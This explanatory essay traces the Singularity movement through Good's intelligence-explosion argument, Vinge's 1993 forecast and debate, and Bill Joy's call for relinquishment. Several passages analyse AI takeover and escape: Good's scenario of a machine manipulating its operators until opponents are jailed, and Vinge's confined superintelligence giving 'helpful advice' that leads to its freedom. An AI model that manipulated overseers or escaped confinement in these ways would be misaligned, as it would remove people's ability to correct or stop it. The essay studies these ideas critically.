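# How the Singularity movement sees the threat from intelligent machines

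## The Singularity movement and its central argument

The Singularity is a predicted time when greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Since the 1990s, a loose movement of writers, institutes, conferences and schools has treated it as likely within decades and as something to prepare for. Most of its members expect it to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect AGI to be followed soon by superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Members have never agreed on whether to welcome the Singularity.

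A few names recur in discussions of the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, forecast in 1993 that the human era would soon end. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, plots the growth of computing and extends the curves to predict dates. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, asked scientists in 2000 to give up some lines of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped to found the Singularity Institute that year to bring about superintelligence, and later became one of the best-known people warning against it. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started a conference series called the Singularity Summits in 2006. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, promotes "abundance", a future in which technology makes goods and services cheap enough for all. He and Kurzweil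 founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California and teaches business people about fast-moving technologies.

Most of these people lean, openly or not, on one short argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and had helped to build some of the first electronic computers. He tried out his ideas on intelligent machines in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then wrote them up. The core of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up a single paragraph:

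1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

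Step 3 is stronger than it looks, at least for one round of design. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it turns out to be better than they are at designing machines. Then it can design a better machine than they could, and so one better than itself. But Good compares the machine with any one clever person, while thousands of people work on a modern computer. A machine could be better at design than any single engineer and still be worse at it than the industry as a whole.

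Step 4 requires more, because each improvement has to lead to others and the gains must not shrink too fast. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky described a threshold for this by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off an average of *k* further improvements of about the same size, one initial improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9, and the process then stops. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something physical stops it.

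Good's definition does not fix *k*. A machine can be far better than people at design and still find each new improvement much harder than the last. So "unquestionably" was too strong, and the movement's own theorists came to treat the matter as unsettled. A later and much longer paper by Yudkowsky on the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment" calls it an open problem. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* split Good's loop into three (better AI software, better chip designs, more chip factories), each with its own delays, so one loop might accelerate out of control while another advances slowly. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. By December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was calling for limits on it.

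The argument also assumes that somebody can build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the price. He had explained his reasoning in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would mean spending many times more, and getting from the baby to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

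Good had little evidence beyond programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and high hopes for artificial neural networks, which he had evaluated for IBM. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and three years later called one more probable than not within the twentieth century. None had appeared by either date. He was much closer on the method. In his 1965 paper he expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are very large neural networks.

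### Promise and threat in one paper

Good's paper begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." A few pages later, he says that people may not be able to control it. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the famous paragraph usually omit both the paper's opening sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits both and ends the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make," which makes the paragraph read as a plain promise.

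Good's proviso is that the machine must be willing to explain to its builders how to keep it under control, which means that its goodwill has to come first. He had been considering related ideas for years. A timeline of early ideas by the blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good says the explosion could end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that what matters is to give the machines the aim of serving people. In the 1962 essay, he asks for machines that are properly "motivated" and worries about the unemployment they would cause. He also wants there eventually to be only one machine, under United Nations control, in case rival machines came into conflict.

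In 1951 Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought they would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). By 1970 Good thought that this would fail. In his scenario, the machine recommends its own operators, and suggests paying them well and choosing older men who don't fear for their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, then has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. It never needs to break out, because people follow its advice at each step. This is a story rather than evidence, but it illustrates a real weakness of the off switch, which works only as long as somebody is willing and able to use it.

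Good ended up a pessimist. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, for an award from a society of computer engineers. He quoted his opening sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died. The biography supports Barrat's own conviction that the explosion would end badly, but the words are Good's. Over thirty-three years Good had kept the same argument but changed his view of how the people building the machine would behave.

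### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Good never used the word "singularity". It entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memorial article for his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. Ulam paraphrases the conversation and does not say which of the two men came up with the phrase.

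Judging by the report, neither man was talking about intelligent machines. Vinge (1993) noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Vinge had first used the word in print ten years earlier, in the magazine *Omni*. Others have since applied it to Good's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as a common name for the intelligence explosion.

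The word "Singularity" covers several ideas, and Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is still the most convenient way to sort them. He distinguishes three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He belongs to one of them, which may bias his criticisms of the other two.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can use them to predict when AI will arrive. On this view, the main threat is that many kinds of dangerous tools, including engineered germs and AI, will arrive faster than laws and habits can adjust. This could cause harm even if no machine had goals of its own. If the curves hold, people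 at least know roughly how long they have to prepare.

**The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and this school holds that once something smarter does the work, the future will become stranger than most science fiction. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything past that point, just as you could not predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. The danger is that nobody can check whether a plan is safe in a world nobody can picture. But the chess example also shows that some prediction is possible, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's moves can still guess very well who will win. Similarly, if machines and people came to compete for the same scarce things, one could say something about the result without knowing how it would come about.

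**The intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. A mind that can improve minds creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop runs at the speed of transistors and produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits. On this view, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first such machine's goals, because it may advance too fast for anyone to correct it. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want, therefore has to succeed before the machine exists. Each of the other two schools either leaves more room for learning from mistakes or gives no advice.

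The three core claims support one another, and a person can hold them all. Good's paper hints at the event horizon when he asks, of machines that other machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The strong versions of the claims, however, contradict one another. A forecast for the year 2099 that extends today's growth in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the event horizon, under which such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, under which progress would be faster than the old curve predicts. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism", the vague notion that some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen.

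### Who counts as a Singularitarian

The meaning of the movement's name for its members has also changed. Mark Plus, a writer among the Extropians (a circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts), coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted a more demanding definition. In April 1999 he announced a Singularitarian mailing list, in *LIST* (Yudkowsky 1999), that people could join only with approval. By his own account, preserved on the Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it.

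*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and works to that end". Merely thinking the Singularity probable was no longer enough. A Singularitarian also had to believe that the Singularity would come about by natural means, with no magic or prophecy in the engineering, and that it should be for everybody. Someone who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Optimism was not required, and a Singularitarian could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as he expected to die too.

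The word "Singularitarian" did not keep its strict sense. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* applies it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which can include people who dread it. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* cites that book as an example of the looser use. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses the word for a set of views about AGI. Yudkowsky now campaigns against building superintelligence, so he would probably not meet the definition he set in 2000.

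### Doubt and fear

Two groups urge caution about the Singularity, and they agree on very little. One doubts that superintelligence is coming, while the other fears that it is coming and will go badly.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi doubts that intelligent machines are a threat. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he writes that Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson have no understanding or consciousness and lack the intelligence "even of a mouse". The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race. Floridi agrees that it could, but says the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The journalist John Horgan is blunter. He opens *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, in Scientific American, by saying he is astonished that smart people believe things he finds "preposterous",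 and he gives Yudkowsky as one of two examples.

Hawking, the later Good and the later Yudkowsky belong to the other camp, which fears intelligent machines. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, rightly treats Floridi and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length on the risks of superintelligence, as opposing thinkers. In a newspaper, both can appear to be just critics of the technologists' hopes. But Floridi wants people to drop the subject and attend to real problems, while the fearful camp wants work on safety to start early, since it may be too late once the machine is running.

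People who fear intelligent machines are often unsure when they will arrive. The Singularity Institute said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and suspected that AI needed new insight more than faster chips. Nor do people need to be confident that such machines will arrive at all to fear them. In 1970 Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine was worth preparing for, because the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad". He proposed an association to study the question and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. A five percent chance would still be enough for Good's argument. Rejecting it would require arguing that the chance is far smaller, or that nothing useful can be done in advance.

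Progress in AI affects the two camps' arguments differently. Machines have far surpassed Deep Blue and Watson, which is strong evidence against doubts about what machines can do but does not affect Floridi's point about consciousness. For those who fear intelligent machines, the same progress brings the danger nearer without showing that it is real. Whether it is real depends on how capable systems behave when their goals conflict with their makers' wishes, and on whether people can still correct them.

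## Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He then asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could guide events well enough to survive.

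The economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 of them did, and Vinge answered them. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute.

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

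- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single mind.
- Interfaces tie people so closely to computers that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes to superhuman intelligence, presumably since only one of them has to work. But he said the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together.

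His main evidence was that hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. To estimate how far it still had to go, he relied on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, had held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe. If so, the machines might be ten billion times too weak.

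That disagreement matters more than Vinge acknowledged. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it takes 15 years to grow by a factor of a thousand and 50 years to grow by a factor of ten billion. Counting from 1992, parity would come in 2007 on the first view and in 2042 on the second, even if the trend never slows.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. So Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He does not say how he got them. Moravec's range, counted from the workshop, is nearly the same, from 2002 to 2032, but it is for hardware. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and to come only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, so he seems to have left very little time for developing it.

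Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen who replied, described the software problem well. If engineers can model a small insect now and have a million times more computing power in forty years, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". This was a fair objection in 1998, but computing power has mattered more than his objection implied. Today's leading systems owe much of their ability to the enormous amount of computation used to train them.

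### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind that he admitted was hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence covered only the weak kind. Strongly superhuman minds could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, so the idea of a separate, lasting self would stop making sense.

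Vinge's dog example also raises a problem for his own forecast. If speed alone cannot give a dog human insight, it is not obvious that speed would make a human-level machine strongly superhuman. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, made this objection in his reply. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He also argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would speed up a great deal over years, decades or even centuries.

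Hanson doubted that smarter minds would build even smarter ones at an accelerating pace, since people tend to make the easy improvements first. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but chips were not improving any faster, because designing them had also become harder. He argued that a one-off gain in intelligence produces a one-off jump in output and gives no reason to expect permanently faster growth.

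Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, answered that computers might simply have been too weak to affect growth so far, and that this could change once they did most of the world's thinking. Hanson replied that even if growth did track total computing power, the economy would take perhaps two years to double, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It may not be, but the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even Hanson's sceptical case would be the most drastic economic change in history.

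Vinge softened his claim that the future would be unknowable. Nick Bostrom had objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. In *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Vinge's refined term was "qualitatively less understandable", and Hanson now wanted to discuss the timing. But Vinge's (1998) own post, also headed *Singularity*, reduced his case to two points, neither of which concerned speed. He argued that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand. Hanson gave up, and complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast things would move but was not willing to defend them.

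### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it or control it

Vinge thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that the machine Good imagined would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He then argued that a ban would fail, and that confinement and rules would fail too, before considering how bad the result might be.

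Vinge argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed a ban would fail even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. If he was right, Bill Joy's later appeal to scientists to stop their research could not have succeeded.

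This argument is too strong. Countries race when the winner gains something, but Vinge also argues that nobody will be able to control the machine, so the winner would lose along with everyone else. Governments that truly believed this would have good reason to hold back and monitor each other. A better version of his argument is that the rewards come gradually. Each improvement benefits whoever makes it, and nobody knows which one will go too far. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers, who would say they had been "just tweaking some parameters".

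History does not fully support Vinge either. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, noted in his reply that the United States could not keep nuclear weapons to itself, though the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread. They did better than Vinge's argument would predict, even though they did not achieve a ban.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, proposed confining superhuman machines, either by locking them up or by binding them with rules, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", even for a machine that was only weakly superhuman. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did, so that the prisoner had a year of thinking for every half-minute of the jailers' time. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, the prisoner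 would offer "helpful advice" that also happened to lead to freedom.

The jailers of a confined machine could ignore all its advice, but then they would have no use for it, so they can make the machine safer only by making it less useful. That part of the argument holds up. But More's point about experiments applies here too, since a machine with endless time and little information may still misjudge the world outside. Vinge also assumes that the machine would want to escape, as a person would, but he gives no reason why it should. Bostrom replied that it is wrong to think any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt. He wrote that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology and would keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake. That answers Vinge's assumption, but it makes safety depend on nobody making such a mistake.

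Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. His argument depends on how much the rules would reduce ability, which he did not estimate. So far the loss looks tolerable, since the companies with the strongest public models in 2026 all train them to follow rules and have kept their lead. But the rules work imperfectly, and no one has tested them on a machine that far surpasses people in general ability.

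Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out, and he thought that might not be the scariest possibility. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger ones. Some might only process signals. Others, perhaps the nearest thing to humans left, might be quite human-like but have a single-minded dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

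Vinge suggested only one reason why superior minds might be kind. He remembered Good proposing a "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the idea, but he could not find the source, and he admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following the rule.

The comparison with animals shows that a cleverer species can treat others terribly, but not that it will. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested comparing the relationship between superintelligent machines and people to that between people and bacteria, which can both claim to dominate the Earth because they live such different lives. He added that intelligence and the wish to rule do not always go together, and that "Feynman never ran for President". This is a reasonable objection to treating domination as certain, but it is less comforting if the machines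 need the same land and energy as people, which Nielsen did not claim to rule out.

Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote in the exchange that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was "with Them".

### Making people smarter instead

Vinge thought people could not prevent the Singularity, so he looked for ways to influence how it began. His main candidate was intelligence amplification, using computers or biology to make people smarter instead of building a separate machine mind. He said this was already happening, mostly without anyone recognising it, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought improving the human mind would be much easier than making a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building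 it.

Vinge's list of projects included admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments and developing software that would let a group of people think better than its members could alone. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. He also proposed connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures to see how they would develop. The internet was progressing faster than anything else on the list, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first.

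Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a mind from scratch, but by the end of his essay he no longer believed he had shown this. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also evolved to be competitive over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human. Vinge was sure only that amplification might give people more options.

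Even the best result, in which people became their own successors and lived for as long as they liked, troubled Vinge. A mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape after a few thousand years, while one that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person it had once been.

Vinge was probably wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building machine intelligence. Computers and the internet have made people far more capable, but machine intelligence has advanced faster. Chess, Vinge's own example, shows this. Garry Kasparov helped to launch contests between human-computer teams in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat the best programs. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. By 1998 Vinge had become less hopeful. In his post to the mailing list, he agreed that amplification might develop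 slowly, and he ranked it joint third among the likely futures. He ranked first a "very hard takeoff", meaning an extremely sudden one. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learned to manage the complexity of their software.

### The signs he told people to watch for

Much of what the essay predicts would be difficult to check, but Vinge described what people would see if the Singularity were not coming. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines could not really think, or neurons might be far more powerful than most people believed. In that case, he wrote, the growth of hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complicated work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. People would probably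 remember that period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

Vinge's warning sign did not appear. Clock speeds stopped rising much around 2005, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power continued to grow. Software now does most of the detailed work of laying out a chip. The absence of the warning sign counts in Vinge's favour, although it rules out only one of the ways he could have been wrong. He kept looking for others, and his list of his own nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

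Vinge also gave vaguer signs that the Singularity was coming. Critics of machine intelligence would have good press for a while, and they did. Radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades, though he partly withdrew this sign, admitting that he might only be "losing [his] imagination" with age. Economists can measure one of the signs, the loss of work to automation. Vinge expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs", leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true.

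In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US. The figures, which Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, look at first like what Vinge had in mind. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the wider economy.

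The researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies that hired far too many people during the pandemic may still be correcting for it. A different set of baseline years would also give a different shortfall. RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It is a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

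Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) provide better evidence that AI is responsible for some of this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The result held when they left out technology firms, and they controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces people's work instead of helping with it.

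A labour market that keeps its experienced professionals and stops hiring beginners resembles an early version of Vinge's shrinking elite, but it is far from true technological unemployment. According to the combined figures, the whole economy has gained about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023. Even much larger job losses would be weak evidence about superintelligence, because AI that never improved beyond its current level could still put many office workers out of a job.

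### What is left of the dates

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and it was impressive but not a greater-than-human intelligence. In the essay itself, Vinge says that greater-than-human intelligence will be created within the thirty years, and it was not. A defender could argue that the necessary chips and methods already existed, but that would support only the weaker claim in his abstract, where he promises "the technological means" by then.

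The latest date in Vinge's forecast, 2030, has not yet passed. AI now beats the best people at some demanding intellectual work but remains unreliable at other work, so it would be rash to dismiss the forecast. Vinge, who died in March 2024, left no test for deciding whether the event had happened, and in 1998 he allowed that a Singularity might occur without anyone recognising it. He also gave no probability, saying only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside his range of dates.

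Vinge was vaguer still about what would follow. He said the "Post-Human era" might arrive a month or two after the first superhuman intelligence, or perhaps a day or two. So far AI has improved over years, in public and at several companies at once, which looks more like a slow takeoff than the sudden one he considered most likely. But he was predicting what would happen after a machine surpassed human intelligence in general, and no machine has done that yet.

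## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research and Ray Kurzweil's answer

Vinge had argued that no ban on dangerous machines could work. Seven years later, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy asked scientists to give up dangerous research anyway, in genetics and nanotechnology as well as intelligent machines. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had helped to design several microprocessors.

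Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traces his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was talking to the philosopher John Searle after a technology conference when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil said that progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, was telling him they were close. Searle's objection was little comfort, since a machine can do harm without being conscious.

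Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes people becoming nearly immortal by merging with their machines. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. The passage that troubled him most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The book doesn't name Kaczynski until the next page. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning" in the passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions as they found out who had written the quotation.

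### Dependence without a takeover

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In one scenario, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, and society grows so complicated that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. The machines are then in control, although nobody handed them power and they never seized it, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the other scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work.

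In Good's 1970 story, people also follow a machine's advice one step at a time, but that machine is working against its opponents. Kaczynski's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a hostile machine, though it depends on people letting their own skills lapse. They could keep enough trained staff to run power grids and hospitals by hand, but that costs money, and a company or country that didn't spend it would have an advantage until something went wrong.

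Joy found a related argument in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. When North and South America joined, mammals from the north displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, though their bodies and nervous systems were only slightly better. Moravec expected robot industries to do the same to people in a completely free market, by competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he said governments could tax the robots and support everyone in style, "perhaps for a long while". That would require people to still control taxation, which Kaczynski's argument puts in doubt.

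Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was probably right, but this was also how Kaczynski thought people would lose control.

### Why Joy thought these technologies were different

Joy's own contribution was to connect robots with genetics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but something that makes one copy of itself every hour, and whose copies do the same, becomes more than 16 million in a day. He feared that genetics could produce an engineered plague and that nanotechnology could produce what specialists called "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply by consuming living things until nothing else is left.

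Joy also thought small groups would be able to use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, and twentieth-century biological and chemical weapons usually took large-scale programmes. Joy wrote that the new technologies would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies rather than armies were doing most of the research, so the knowledge would be harder to keep secret.

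Joy went too far in claiming that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use these technologies as weapons. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and trained scientists. Growing and spreading a germ takes practical skill that is hard to get from a textbook. A machine that can coach a beginner through the difficult steps would lower that barrier, and the leading AI companies now test their models for this ability. In his essay, Joy treated genetics and robotics as separate dangers and did not foresee that one might make the other worse.

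Joy also misjudged software. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, and he thought runaway copying on them was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. The replicating robots he feared would be physical. But today's AI is software, so anyone with a model's files and enough computers can run thousands of copies without building anything.

Joy's forecasts had mixed results. He thought molecular assemblers, the machines behind the gray goo scenario, would quite likely become possible within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He also expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030. A single AI chip already comes close to that or exceeds it, though at lower precision and a much higher price.

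Joy quoted other people's estimates of the risk rather than calculating his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both figures are personal judgements, but Kurzweil's is still surprising because he was supposed to be the optimist, and his estimate allows for a nearly one in two chance of disaster.

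Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, was unimpressed. He told Markoff (2000), a technology reporter, that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by saying that the next generation of it was really different. Joy's essay makes the same claim. A long record of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The record also does not answer Joy's specific point about replication.

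### Relinquishment

Joy considered two alternatives before he proposed giving up dangerous research. One was to settle other planets, but this would abandon most people, and the settlers might take the same dangers with them. The other was to build defences, such as Eric Drexler's idea of a nanotechnological immune system for the whole planet. Joy objected that such a system could attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as the body's immune system does in autoimmune disease. Kurzweil later answered that nobody would give up their own immune system for that reason. But a planetary immune system that failed in this way might harm everybody rather than one person.

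The only option Joy saw left was what he called relinquishment, in which people deliberately stop developing technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. International treaties followed, against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

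The reasoning behind the American decision partly answers Vinge's argument against bans. Biological weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so a rich country that invents them is doing the difficult work for its poorer enemies and may be safer if it stops. Leading AI companies have a similar problem, since rivals can copy much of what they discover at a fraction of the cost. But the United States gave up little in 1969 because it already had nuclear weapons, while a company that gave up advanced AI would be giving up its main product.

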